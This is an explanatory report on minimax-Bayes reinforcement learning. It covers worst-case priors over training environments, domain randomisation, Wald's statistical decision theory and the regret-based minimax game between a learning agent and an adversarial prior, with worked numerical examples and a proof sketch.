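# Minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning: robust policies from a worst-case prior over training environments

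## Training on many environments to do well in a new one

Minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning is a method for training agents to act in environments their designers cannot describe in advance. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Much of this training happens in simulation, often across many environments, in the hope that the agent will also do well in a new one. The designers have to choose how often the agent trains in each environment, and its behaviour depends a good deal on that choice. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) studies a worst-case rule for choosing, which is to find the mix of environments that is hardest for even a well-prepared agent and train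 the agent on that mix.

### Environments, policies and utility

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, a reward function, and a horizon T, the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a maze, for example, the state is the agent's square, the actions are the four directions, and the agent earns a reward at the exit. Here, an *environment* means one fully specified task of this kind. When software generates tasks from parameters, such as the positions of the walls, researchers usually call each task a *level*.

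Often the agent cannot see the whole state, which is called partial observability. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which has cameras and other sensors but no complete picture of the city. Partial observability takes a slightly unusual form here, because an agent that sees its own position perfectly may still not know which environment it is in, for example when two mazes look identical from the starting square.

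A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while an adaptive policy may use everything the agent has observed so far, which lets the agent learn during an episode without any change to its parameters. In a single known MDP, some memoryless policy is optimal, provided the state records how much time is left. Memory can help a lot when the MDP is unknown, because the agent may be able to tell from its first few steps which MDP it is in. Engineers commonly build adaptive policies from recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from step to step.

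The utility U(π, μ) is the average total reward that policy π collects over an episode in environment μ. Many training algorithms increase it with policy gradients. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ. The agent plays some episodes, and the algorithm uses them to estimate ∇J(θ), the direction in which changing θ increases the expected total reward J(θ) fastest. It then updates the parameters by θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α sets the step size, and repeats the process.

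### Zero-shot transfer and domain randomisation

Engineers might train a walking robot in a physics simulator and then use it on floors whose friction they haven't measured. If they simulate only one friction value, they get a controller for floors with that friction. With domain randomisation, the simulator instead draws a new friction value at the start of each episode from a fixed distribution, usually uniform over some range. The value stays constant throughout the episode, and the agent must act without being told what it is.

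What the engineers want is zero-shot transfer, meaning good performance in an environment the agent never met in training, with no further training there. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the set-up with Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels come from a random seed. The agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps and then faces levels from the full range. Its score is an average over the test levels, so even the test presupposes some distribution over environments. (Some researchers use "zero-shot RL" for a different problem, in which the environment stays the same and the reward function is new. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, uses it that way.)

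In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a wide range of conditions, such as friction values, is enough to do well in a new environment. They used 18 simulated control tasks and three common learning algorithms, and randomised friction, mass, damping, actuator strength and link length over four ranges of increasing width. For friction, the narrowest range was 0.7 to 1.3 times the normal value and the widest was 0.3 to 2.0. One set of test environments had parameters outside the narrowest range, with friction of 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.3 to 1.5 times normal.

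Training on the two widest ranges did not consistently give the best results, even though those ranges contained the test environments. On a task in which a simulated finger must spin a hinged body, the narrowest range did well although every test environment lay outside it. Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wider range makes the learning problem harder and leaves less experience for any one part of the range. They report transfer for the best of several training runs, so their comparison reflects what each range can achieve more than its typical result. Still, it is evidently not enough for the training range to include the environment the agent will face, and the proportions of the training environments matter too.

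### Best on average, poor in a rare environment

Domain randomisation aims to maximise average utility over the training environments. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) constructed a small example in which this fails badly. Here is the example with their formula set to an episode of 100 steps.

An agent faces one of 405 equally likely environments and has two actions, A and B. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 per step in every environment. Action B gives less than 0.25 per step in 404 of them and 1 per step in the last. Trying B even once therefore loses more than 0.25 in each of the 404 environments, or more than 101 in total, and can gain at most 50 in the one where B is better. So the policy with the highest average reward never tries B. In that one environment, the agent gets 50 instead of the possible 100 and never learns that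 B is better.

An agent could instead try B on the first step and then keep to whichever action gives more reward. If the rewards contain no noise, this agent loses less than 0.5 in any ordinary environment and nothing in the rare one. Its average is lower by less than 0.4, out of about 50. Most people would probably call this the better policy, but uniform training selects against it. Raising the rare environment's share of training from 1/405 to 1% reverses this, because trying B once then raises the average.

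Chen and colleagues bound how badly the best-on-average policy can do in any one environment. Suppose some policy falls short of the best possible utility by at most C in every environment. The best-on-average policy then has an average shortfall of at most C. Since a shortfall is never negative, that policy's shortfall in an environment with probability w is at most C/w. The guarantee is good for common environments but weakens as they get rarer.

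They show that the shortfall grows only about as fast as the square root of the horizon when the set of environments is fixed and finite and the agent can always get from any state to any other in reasonable time. The loss per step therefore shrinks as episodes get longer. This result doesn't cover the example with A and B, because the number of environments there grows with the horizon.

Some failures also remain whatever the training distribution. In another of their constructions, the agent must begin by picking one of M actions. Each action leads to a different state that the agent can never leave. Only one of these states gives any reward, and which one it is depends on the environment. The agent can't observe anything beforehand that would reveal the right choice. For any policy, there is therefore an environment in which it picks wrongly with probability at least 1 − 1/M.

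### A belief, or a sampling rate

A probability distribution over environments is called a prior, written β. The utility of a policy under a prior is the weighted average

U(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U(π, μ),

with the sum running over the environments μ (an integral replaces it when there are infinitely many). Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, pointed out that β has two interpretations. It can be a belief: how likely the agent, or its designer, takes each environment to be. Or it can be the distribution from which the environment really comes. In simulated training the trainer controls that distribution, and β(μ) is simply the share of episodes that take place in μ.

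Both readings apply to domain randomisation. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) describes the method as specifying a prior over simulator parameters and seeking the best policy under that prior. If an engineer samples friction uniformly and training succeeds completely, the robot behaves as if every friction value in the range were equally likely, though the engineer may not believe they are.

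The formula is the same whether β is a belief or a sampling rate, but the standards for choosing β differ. A belief can be wrong, and it should follow the evidence about which environments the agent will face. A sampling rate is judged only by how useful it is, so a trainer may give 1% of the episodes to an environment that almost certainly will not occur, because the agent learns something there that it would otherwise miss. Kirk and colleagues identify a separate class of problems in which the learning algorithm may adjust the sampling rate during training, within a fixed set of training environments. Methods for automatic environment design use this kind of freedom.

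Given a prior β, the Bayes-optimal policy is the adaptive policy π with the highest U(π, β). It tries an unfamiliar action when the expected benefit of knowing the result, under β, exceeds the expected loss of reward from trying it. So the Bayes-optimal policy for the 405 environments ignores B under the uniform prior, but tests it when the rare environment has a 1% share of the prior.

Computing such a policy is hard because an adaptive policy must specify what to do after every possible history. With five states and two actions, each step can continue in ten ways, so there are a million possible histories by the seventh decision. A deterministic memoryless policy for the same problem is a table with five entries, and only 32 such tables exist. The number of adaptive policies grows at least exponentially with the horizon, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that in general one can only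 approximate the best of them. They limited episodes to five steps in an experiment that required exact solutions.

### Which prior?

When recordings from the real system are available, the prior can be fitted to them before training. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a form of domain randomisation that chooses the distribution under which the recordings are most probable. They prove that with enough data the fitted prior approaches the true parameters, provided that several assumptions hold. Two seem especially demanding. The simulator must be able to represent the real system, and the recordings must be rich enough to distinguish one set of parameters from another. The method also requires recordings from the system in which the agent will work, which nobody has for a robot that will be used in future customers' homes.

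This report is about which prior an agent's designers should train it on when they have no reliable information about where it will work.

The usual default is a uniform prior, but it is not quite neutral. A uniform distribution over friction differs from a uniform distribution over the logarithm of friction, and the example with A and B shows that equal shares can amount to ignoring an environment. Ollivier, working on unknown reward functions, argues for a mixture of several deliberately uninformative priors because it has the best chance of covering whatever tasks turn up. This is sensible, though the friction experiments are a reason not to expect too much from coverage alone. There is probably no prior that suits every problem. Kirk and colleagues think it unlikely that generalisation can be improved in every setting, since a gain in some can be a loss in others. Choosing a prior therefore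 requires some assumption about which environments are possible.

The minimax-Bayes approach starts with a given set of possible environments and uses the prior that an opponent would choose to hurt the agent without knowing its policy. The usual measure of harm is regret, the gap between what a policy earns in an environment and the most that any policy could earn there. In the example above, the opponent would raise the rare environment's share only until trying B was just barely worthwhile, somewhere between 0.5% and 1%.

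Androulakis and Dimitrakakis had already proposed worst-case priors for MDPs in their short 2014 paper, but they found no useful way to compute the policies for larger problems. The 2023 paper by Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis, Hannes Eriksson, Divya Grover and Emilio Jorge developed the proposal into a general treatment, with theorems, algorithms and experiments on small problems. In these experiments, the worst-case prior differed between settings, and the policies trained against it were more robust than policies tuned to a uniform prior.

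## Worst-case priors in decision theory

Minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning takes its central idea from statistics. In the 1930s and 1940s, Abraham Wald worked out how to choose a procedure when the probability of each state of the world is unknown. He came to treat the choice as a game in which the worst-case prior is the opponent's best strategy.

### Wald's game against nature

Suppose a buyer has to accept or reject a large batch of goods without knowing what proportion of them is defective. Inspecting every unit would cost too much, so the buyer decides from a sample. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, uses this example to introduce a general kind of problem. The problem has a set of possible states of the world, here the possible proportions of defective units. A decision rule δ specifies which observations to make and what to do after every possible result. The risk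 r(F, δ) is the expected loss from using δ when the true state is F, including the cost of the observations. In reinforcement learning, an environment takes the place of F and an adaptive policy takes the place of δ.

If the buyer has a prior ξ over the states, each rule has an average risk r(ξ, δ). A rule with the lowest average risk is a Bayes rule for ξ, the counterpart of a Bayes-optimal policy. Wald thought that in many problems no such prior exists, or nobody knows it. In those cases he considered it reasonable to use a minimax rule, which makes the highest risk over all the states as low as possible.

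In the game, nature picks the state and the experimenter picks the rule, neither knowing the other's choice, and the experimenter then pays nature r(F, δ). Nature may randomise, and a randomised choice of state is simply a prior. Let B(ξ) be the lowest average risk that any rule can achieve against the prior ξ. A prior ξ₀ is *least favourable* if

B(ξ₀) ≥ B(ξ) for every prior ξ.

The experimenter may know ξ₀ and prepare for it perfectly, and will still do no better than against any other prior.

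Under fairly general conditions, it makes no difference who commits first:

min over δ of max over F of r(F, δ) = max over ξ of min over δ of r(ξ, δ).

In the minimax problem, the experimenter first chooses a rule, and nature responds with the worst state for that rule. In the maximin problem, nature first chooses a prior, and the experimenter responds with a Bayes rule for it. When the two problems have the same value and a least favourable prior exists, every minimax rule is a Bayes rule for that prior, so a trainer can look for a robust policy by looking for the least favourable prior.

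Wald outlined the minimax rule in 1939 and recognised its connection with game theory in 1945. John von Neumann had proved the original minimax theorem in 1928, and a biography hosted by the University of St Andrews mentions disagreement over how much Wald's idea owed to that theorem. The early results needed restrictive assumptions. Wald's article *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), which shares its title with his later book, removed several of them and proved that minimax rules exist under rather weak conditions.

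### Observations that cost something

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied a decision maker who, at each stage, either stops and acts or takes another observation at a cost. They described the best rule in general and found explicit solutions for a choice between two actions with random sampling and linear costs. A reinforcement learning agent deciding whether to try an unfamiliar action faces a similar choice, but its actions can also change the state it is in.

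The link between worst cases and probability distributions extends to opponents who can react. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) analyses a game of T rounds. In each round, a learner makes a choice and an opponent sees it before picking the loss. Under suitable convexity conditions, being able to react gives the opponent no advantage, because the lowest regret the learner can guarantee equals the highest regret the opponent could cause by announcing a random process beforehand and drawing every move from it.

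### When a Bayes rule is also minimax

Finding a least favourable prior directly means comparing all priors. A well-known theorem often provides a shortcut: *if δ is a Bayes rule for some prior ξ, and δ has the same risk c in every state, then δ is minimax and ξ is least favourable.*

Any other rule's highest risk is at least its average risk under ξ. That average is at least c, because δ has the lowest average risk under ξ and its average is c. Hence no rule has a highest risk below c. If nature switches to a different prior, the experimenter can keep using δ and still have an average risk of c, so the lowest achievable average risk under any other prior is at most c.

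Wald's slightly weaker condition is that the highest risk of δ equals its average risk under ξ. The risk may then be lower in states to which ξ gives no probability.

### Estimating the bias of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p. A statistician tosses it n times, sees X heads, and estimates p by d, with loss (d − p)². The obvious estimate is the frequency X/n. Its risk is p(1 − p)/n, which is highest for a fair coin, at 1/(4n).

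A convenient family of priors is Beta(a, a), with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(a−1). It is uniform when a = 1 and bunches around 1/2 as a grows. The Bayes rule for this prior is

d = (X + a)/(n + 2a),

as if the statistician had already seen a heads and a tails. Its risk is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias:

[np(1 − p) + a²(1 − 2p)²]/(n + 2a)².

Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the numerator equals a² + (n − 4a²)p(1 − p). It is constant in p exactly when 4a² = n, so a = √n/2. By the theorem, Beta(√n/2, √n/2) is least favourable, and the minimax estimate has risk 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every p.

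This prior is uniform only at n = 4. At n = 100 it is Beta(5, 5), and the estimate (X + 5)/110 has risk 0.00207, compared with a worst-case risk of 0.0025 for the raw frequency X/100.

The prior concentrates around 1/2 as n increases. Tosses are noisiest for a fair coin, so p is hardest to estimate from them when the coin is nearly fair. But if the prior included only fair coins, the statistician could announce 1/2 every time and never be wrong. The prior therefore needs some spread to make that guess inaccurate, and it needs less when the statistician has more tosses from which to estimate p.

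The least favourable prior makes more sense as a sampling rate, a device for obtaining a rule with a good guarantee, than as a belief. A person's opinion of a coin should not depend on how many tosses they planned, but under this prior it does. Suppose a coin lands heads four times in a row. A statistician who had planned four tosses estimates p at 0.83. One who had planned 100 tosses, and still uses Beta(5, 5) when the experiment stops early, estimates it at 0.64.

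The least favourable prior also depends on the loss function. If the loss is (d − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which penalises errors more heavily for very biased coins, the raw frequency has constant risk 1/n. It is also the Bayes rule for the uniform prior, so the uniform prior is least favourable for every n.

With 100 tosses and ordinary squared error, the minimax estimate does worse than the raw frequency whenever p is below about 0.29 or above 0.71. At p = 0.05, the raw frequency's risk is 0.000475, less than a quarter of the minimax estimate's. The minimax estimate's worst-case risk is 17% lower, but its risk averaged equally over all p is 24% higher, which seems a poor trade-off for most coins.

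### Maximum entropy and the worst case

People often defend uniform priors using entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), which measures the uncertainty in a distribution P. The maximum entropy principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known. If nothing is known and there are finitely many possibilities, that distribution is uniform.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, explain when the maximum-entropy distribution is also the worst case. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability q(x) for each outcome x and loses −log q(x) when x happens. If the outcomes come from P, the best announcement is P, and the expected loss is then the entropy H(P). A forecaster who knows P therefore does worst when P is the allowed distribution with the highest entropy. When the set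 of allowed distributions is closed and convex, announcing this distribution is also the minimax forecast under very general conditions.

For any other loss, Grünwald and Dawid define a generalised entropy, the lowest expected loss anyone can achieve against P. The distribution that maximises it is the worst case for that loss, and need not have the highest ordinary entropy. For example, a forecaster might know only that an outcome is −1, 0 or 1 and that its mean is 0.25. Under the logarithmic loss, the worst-case probabilities of the three outcomes are about 21.6%, 31.8% and 46.6%, respectively. If the forecaster names a single outcome and loses 1 when it is wrong, the worst-case probabilities are 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12.

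A Bayes rule may not be robust, even if it is optimal for the worst-case prior. Suppose the forecaster must guess whether an outcome will be 0 or 1, again losing 1 for a wrong guess. The worst-case prior gives each outcome probability 1/2, and under it every way of guessing has an expected loss of 1/2. "Always guess 0" is therefore a Bayes rule for this prior, but it loses every time if the outcome is always 1. The only minimax rule is to guess 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. A policy that is optimal under the worst-case prior may likewise perform badly in its worst case if other policies are equally good under that prior.

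The worst-case prior and the maximum-entropy prior differ further when the agent can choose what to observe. Suppose an opponent hides a ball in one of three boxes, and an agent loses 1 for guessing the wrong box. If the agent can't look in any box first, the uniform prior is the worst, with an expected loss of 2/3. If the agent can open box 1 before guessing, without penalty, its expected loss under the uniform prior falls to 1/3, because it finds the ball a third of the time and otherwise has an even chance of guessing correctly. The opponent can raise this loss to 1/2 by never using box 1 and choosing between boxes 2 and 3 with equal probability. This prior has less entropy than the uniform one, but opening box 1 resolves none of the agent's uncertainty.

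Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Grünwald and Dawid for the general point that in one-shot experiments the maximum-entropy prior need not be the worst case. (The 2004 paper refers readers to earlier work by Dawid and Sebastiani for experimental design itself.) Its own analysis of regret helps to explain why. Let each parameter value θ determine a distribution P_θ over outcomes, and let P̄ be the average of these distributions under a prior. When regret is the loss, the least favourable prior maximises

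H(P̄) − average of H(P_θ),

which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from learning θ. Spreading probability over parameter values that all predict the same outcomes raises the entropy of the prior without raising this quantity.

Under logarithmic loss, the worst-case prior over a continuous parameter is typically discrete, but in suitably regular problems it approaches a smooth distribution called Jeffreys' prior as the sample size grows. For a coin's probability of heads, Jeffreys' prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), whose density is highest near 0 and 1. Under squared error, the worst-case prior for the same probability is concentrated around 1/2.

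### Regret as the loss

Wald's theory works for many kinds of loss, but in 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage argued that the minimax rule makes sense only if the loss is measured as regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar reason for using regret in reinforcement learning. An opponent trying to minimize the agent's utility can choose environments in which every reward is zero, where all policies are equally bad and there is nothing to learn. Regret is zero in those environments, so an opponent trying to maximize regret has no reason to choose them.

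In a decision about one treatment, a regret-maximising opponent instead chooses an effect of moderate size. Suppose a company tests a change to its product and gets a noisy estimate of the effect, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. It adopts the change if the estimate is positive. If the true effect is h, the expected regret is |h| times the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign. An effect of 0.1σ leads to the wrong decision 46% of the time, but the expected regret is only 0.046σ because the effect is so small. An effect of 3σ is so rarely misjudged that the expected regret is about 0.004σ. Expected regret peaks at 0.17σ when the effect is about 0.75σ in either direction. If effects of that size are possible, a prior that gives each direction probability 1/2 is least favourable. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (Koch, Chou et al., 2026) generalises this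 problem to many groups of users, and proves that adopting the change wherever the estimate is positive is both minimax and a Bayes rule for the least favourable prior.

Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, solved the case where a single randomised trial compares J treatments. The possible average effects form a continuum, but the least favourable prior puts all its probability on J points. A different treatment is best at each point, and the expected regret is the same at all of them. The Bayes rule for this prior is unique, so it is the minimax rule.

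With two treatments, the minimax rule chooses the one with the higher estimate. With three or more, and normally distributed estimates that are not all equally precise, it requires stronger evidence to choose a treatment whose estimate is noisy. This precaution seems sensible, even though it comes from a prior that excludes nearly every possible state of the world. So a prior can be worth training on even if it covers little of the range in which the agent will work.

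### Sets of priors

Designers often know something about where an agent will work, but not enough to settle on one prior. They can specify a set of plausible priors, usually written Γ, and choose the rule that minimizes the highest expected loss across Γ. This approach is called Γ-minimax. It gives an ordinary Bayes rule when Γ contains one prior and Wald's minimax rule when Γ contains every prior. James Berger's 1985 textbook *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis* covers Γ-minimax, and Kleine Buening and colleagues take the minimax-Bayes idea from that book.

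In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had a set of priors and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. One axiom, which expresses a dislike of unknown probabilities, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options find a random mixture of them at least as good as either.

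Their theory explains a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences, because the first requires the probability of black to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. Both make sense for someone who allows any probability of black from 0 to 2/3 and judges each bet by its worst case. The lowest chance of winning is then 1/3 for red and 0 for black, compared with 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

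### Arguments for and against the minimax rule

The argument for choosing a policy this way assumes that its designers can list the environments the agent might face but can't give them reliable probabilities. They can still hardly avoid choosing a prior, because Wald proved that, under general conditions, some Bayes rule or limit of Bayes rules does at least as well as any other rule in every state and better in at least one. If the designers care most about a guarantee that holds in every listed environment, and if regret is the right measure of failure, the least favourable prior leads to the strongest guarantee available.

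An obvious objection is that nature is not hostile. Wald conceded this, and suggested only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter to act as if it were. The guarantee holds either way, because it bounds regret in every environment, however that environment comes about. But it would be much more valuable if nature were hostile. If very biased coins are as likely as fair ones, a statistician who uses the minimax estimate often gives up accuracy for unnecessary protection.

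A related complaint is that the rule discards information. A designer may know that one environment is a thousand times more likely than another, but a rule based on the worst case over all environments ignores this. Adam (2004), in *On the Relation Between Robust and Bayesian Decision Making*, shows that for a class of worst-case problems, the solution is the limit of a sequence of Bayesian solutions. In that limit, the decision maker is infinitely risk-averse and no longer sensitive to the exact probabilities, an attitude few people would endorse in general.

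The objection is strongest when designers have good prior information, but they can use that information to narrow the set of priors. The objection also applies only to what they know beforehand, because the minimax policy still adapts to its observations, as the minimax estimate of the coin's bias does.

Minimax regret has a stranger defect, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can reverse a preference between two others. In this example there are two environments and an agent must choose among policies A, B and C:

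| Policy | Utility in environment 1 | Utility in environment 2 | Highest regret if C is unavailable | Highest regret if C is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 16 | – | 16 |

Without C, the agent should choose A. Adding C raises the best possible result in environment 2 from 10 to 16, so A falls much further short of the best result there and the agent should switch to B. The problem remains when the agent can randomise. The best mixture uses A 54% of the time without C and 8% of the time when C is available, even though it never uses C.

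This reversal is a serious problem for regret as a theory of rational preference. It matters less in reinforcement learning if the designers compare each policy with the best of all possible policies, because there is no further policy to add. The comparison can still shift if they give the agent a new action, or if they measure regret against only the policies they have trained. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum utility avoids the reversal, since B's minimum of 9 is higher than A's minimum of 4 whether or not C is available. But that rule brings back the problem with environments that offer no reward.

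One argument for the minimax rule is that uniform priors depend on the choice of scale. If friction ranges from 0.1 to 1, a uniform prior on the ordinary scale gives values below 0.2 a probability of 11%, while a uniform prior on the logarithmic scale gives them 30%. Entropy doesn't settle which scale to use because, as Grünwald and Dawid point out, the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on a reference measure that someone has to choose.

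The worst-case prior doesn't have this problem. Relabelling the environments doesn't change any policy's regret in any environment, so it doesn't change the minimax policies either. The designers still have to decide which environments belong in the set, and adding a single extreme one can change the worst case and the policy that guards against it.

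## The game between a learner and an adversarial prior

In the reinforcement learning version of Wald's game, the agent picks a policy π to maximize utility or minimize regret, and the opponent picks a prior β over the environments to do the opposite. Simulated training has no real opponent, so the trainer has to work out both choices.

Take an agent that must choose one action without knowing whether it is in environment A or environment B.

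| Action | Utility in A | Utility in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

If A and B are equally likely, left has an average utility of 5, compared with 4 for safe and 3 for right. An agent trained on this uniform prior would therefore learn to go left, but in B it would earn nothing and have a regret of 6.

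### Three kinds of regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish three kinds of regret, which compare the agent with better-informed agents. Let U*(μ) be the highest utility that any policy can achieve in environment μ. The regret of π in μ is

R(π, μ) = U*(μ) − U(π, μ).

This compares the agent with an oracle that knows the environment from the start. Bayesian regret is the average of this quantity over the prior:

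L(π, β) = Σ β(μ) R(π, μ).

Bayes-optimal regret uses a weaker oracle, which knows β but not the environment. If π*(β) is the Bayes-optimal policy for β and U*(β) is its utility, then

R(π, β) = U*(β) − U(π, β).

To see how these fit together, write the Bayesian regret as Σ β(μ)U*(μ) − U(π, β), then subtract and add U*(β):

L(π, β) = [Σ β(μ)U*(μ) − U*(β)] + [U*(β) − U(π, β)].

The left bracket is the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy, and the right bracket is the Bayes-optimal regret of π. Therefore

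L(π, β) = L(π*(β), β) + R(π, β).

Every agent that doesn't know the environment has an average regret of at least L(π*(β), β) under the prior β. Any further regret comes from the policy not being optimal for that prior. Under the uniform prior, an oracle that knows the environment earns 8 on average, left earns 5 and safe earns 4. So safe has a Bayesian regret of 4, of which 3 is unavoidable and 1 comes from not going left.

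Bayes-optimal regret also measures how much reward is lost by training on the wrong prior. Suppose the designers train on the uniform prior and get an agent that goes left, but A then occurs only 20% of the time. Going left earns an average reward of 2, while going right would have earned 4.8, so the regret is 2.8.

### Straight lines and a convex curve

With two environments, a prior is a single number b, the probability of A. The utility of a fixed policy is a straight line in b: 10b for left, 6(1 − b) for right, and a constant 4 for safe. A Bayes-optimal agent picks the policy whose line is highest. It goes right when b is below 1/3, plays safe between 1/3 and 0.4, and goes left above 0.4.

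The resulting curve, U*(β), is convex, meaning that it never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. The upper edge of any set of straight lines is convex, and so is the upper edge of a set of planes, which replace the lines when there are more environments. Convexity also makes sense in terms of information, because an agent that knows only the average of two priors can't do better than one that learns which of the two applies before it acts.

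An oracle that knows the environment earns 6 + 4b, a straight line joining the two ends of the curve. The gap between that line and the curve is the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy. It is zero at both ends, where the prior identifies the environment, and widest at b = 0.4, where the oracle earns 7.6 and the best response earns 4. The line for the policy the agent actually uses lies below the curve, and the gap between them is that policy's Bayes-optimal regret. The two gaps add up to the policy's Bayesian regret, consistent with the formula. Abernethy and colleagues found that the optimal regret in their game of repeated predictions is also a gap between a curved function and an average of its values.

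### Utility or regret as the score

An opponent that minimizes the agent's utility chooses a b where the curve is lowest. The minimum is 4, and any b between 1/3 and 0.4 achieves it. The agent can guarantee 4 by playing safe, so safe is the maximin-utility policy.

An opponent that maximizes regret chooses b = 0.4, where the gap below the oracle's line is widest. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by going left with probability 0.4 and playing safe with probability 0.6. Its expected regret is then 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 in A and 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 in B. Compared with always playing safe, this mixture earns 2.4 more in A and 1.6 less in B.

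Adding an environment C in which every action gives a reward of 0 shows the weakness of utility described earlier. An opponent that minimizes utility puts all its probability on C, and the value of the game falls from 4 to 0. An opponent that maximizes regret puts no probability on C, so the minimax-regret policy and its value of 3.6 stay the same.

Minimax regret is maximin utility with a correction for the best result possible in each environment. If we leave out C and add 4 to every payoff in B, the best result is 10 in both environments and the regrets stay the same. Regret then equals 10 minus utility everywhere, so minimising the highest regret is the same problem as maximising the lowest utility, and the maximin-utility agent switches from safe to the 40:60 mixture.

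The correction doesn't remove differences of scale. If the payoffs in A were ten times as large, perhaps only because someone counted points differently there, safe would have a regret of 60 in A and the minimax-regret agent would go left 91% of the time. Designers who train on a mixture of tasks therefore need a point of reward to mean roughly the same thing in each.

Regret seems the better default for training, because the worst-case prior can't concentrate on hopeless environments. Utility makes more sense when the designers have already removed those environments and the agent needs a minimum level of performance everywhere. For example, a machine that breaks down whenever it earns less than 4 should play safe.

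### An opponent who moves second

Suppose the opponent sees π before choosing β. It then needs only one environment. Bayesian regret is a weighted average of the regrets R(π, μ), and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The opponent reaches that largest number by putting all its probability on the worst environment for π. So for every policy,

max over β of L(π, β) = max over μ of R(π, μ).

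The same is true of Bayes-optimal regret. By the decomposition above, R(π, β) is never larger than L(π, β). The two are equal when β puts all its probability on one environment, because an oracle that knows such a prior also knows the environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted this result from Tor Lattimore's proof for bandits, which are single-state problems where the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards.

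The opponent would choose B against left and A against safe, and it has no preference against the 40:60 mixture. So a policy that does well against every prior is one that does well in every environment, and a trainer can check this by testing the environments one at a time. The result assumes that the opponent may put all the probability on one environment. If the designers forbid such extreme priors, the worst permitted prior may have to mix several environments.

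### Why the game has a value

The game has a value if, as in Wald's theory, it makes no difference who commits first:

max over β of min over π of L(π, β) = min over π of max over β of L(π, β).

The left side is never larger than the right, because a player never does worse by seeing the other's choice first. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal, for both Bayesian regret and utility, when there are finitely many environments, states and actions, the horizon is fixed, and the agent knows the reward function.

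They first reduce the problem to an ordinary table of payoffs. Only finitely many histories can occur, so there are finitely many deterministic adaptive policies. An agent that randomises at each step behaves exactly like one that draws a deterministic policy d at the start, with some probability σ(d), and then follows it. Its Bayesian regret is

Σ Σ β(μ) σ(d) R(d, μ),

with the sums running over environments and deterministic policies. This is a game in which each player picks a probability distribution over a finite list, and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to every such game.

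A geometric argument shows why the theorem is true here:

1. Represent each policy by its list of regrets, one per environment. Left is the point (0, 6), right is (10, 0) and safe is (6, 2). By randomising, the agent can reach every point in the triangle between them. With more environments and policies, the achievable points still form a convex set.
2. Let v be the minimax regret. No achievable point has all its coordinates below v, because the corresponding policy would then have a highest regret below v.
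3. The achievable set therefore doesn't overlap the region where every coordinate is below v. Both are convex, so some straight line separates them (a flat surface if there are more than two environments).
4. The region extends indefinitely towards lower values in every coordinate, so none of the line's coefficients can have the wrong sign. Rescaled to add up to 1, they form a prior. Every policy has a Bayesian regret of at least v under this prior.

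The opponent can therefore announce the prior in step 4 and still cause a regret of v. It can't cause more, because the minimax policy limits the regret to v. In the example, the separating line is 0.4x + 0.6y = 3.6, where x is the regret in A and y is the regret in B. The line passes through the points for left and safe, while the point for right lies just beyond it, with a weighted regret of 4.

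The trainer can use this to check a proposed solution. For any given prior, the lowest achievable expected regret is a lower limit on the minimax regret, and the highest regret of any given policy is an upper limit. The uniform prior gives a lower limit of 3, and going left gives an upper limit of 6. The prior with 0.4 on A gives a lower limit of 3.6, and the 40:60 mixture gives an upper limit of 3.6, so both must be optimal.

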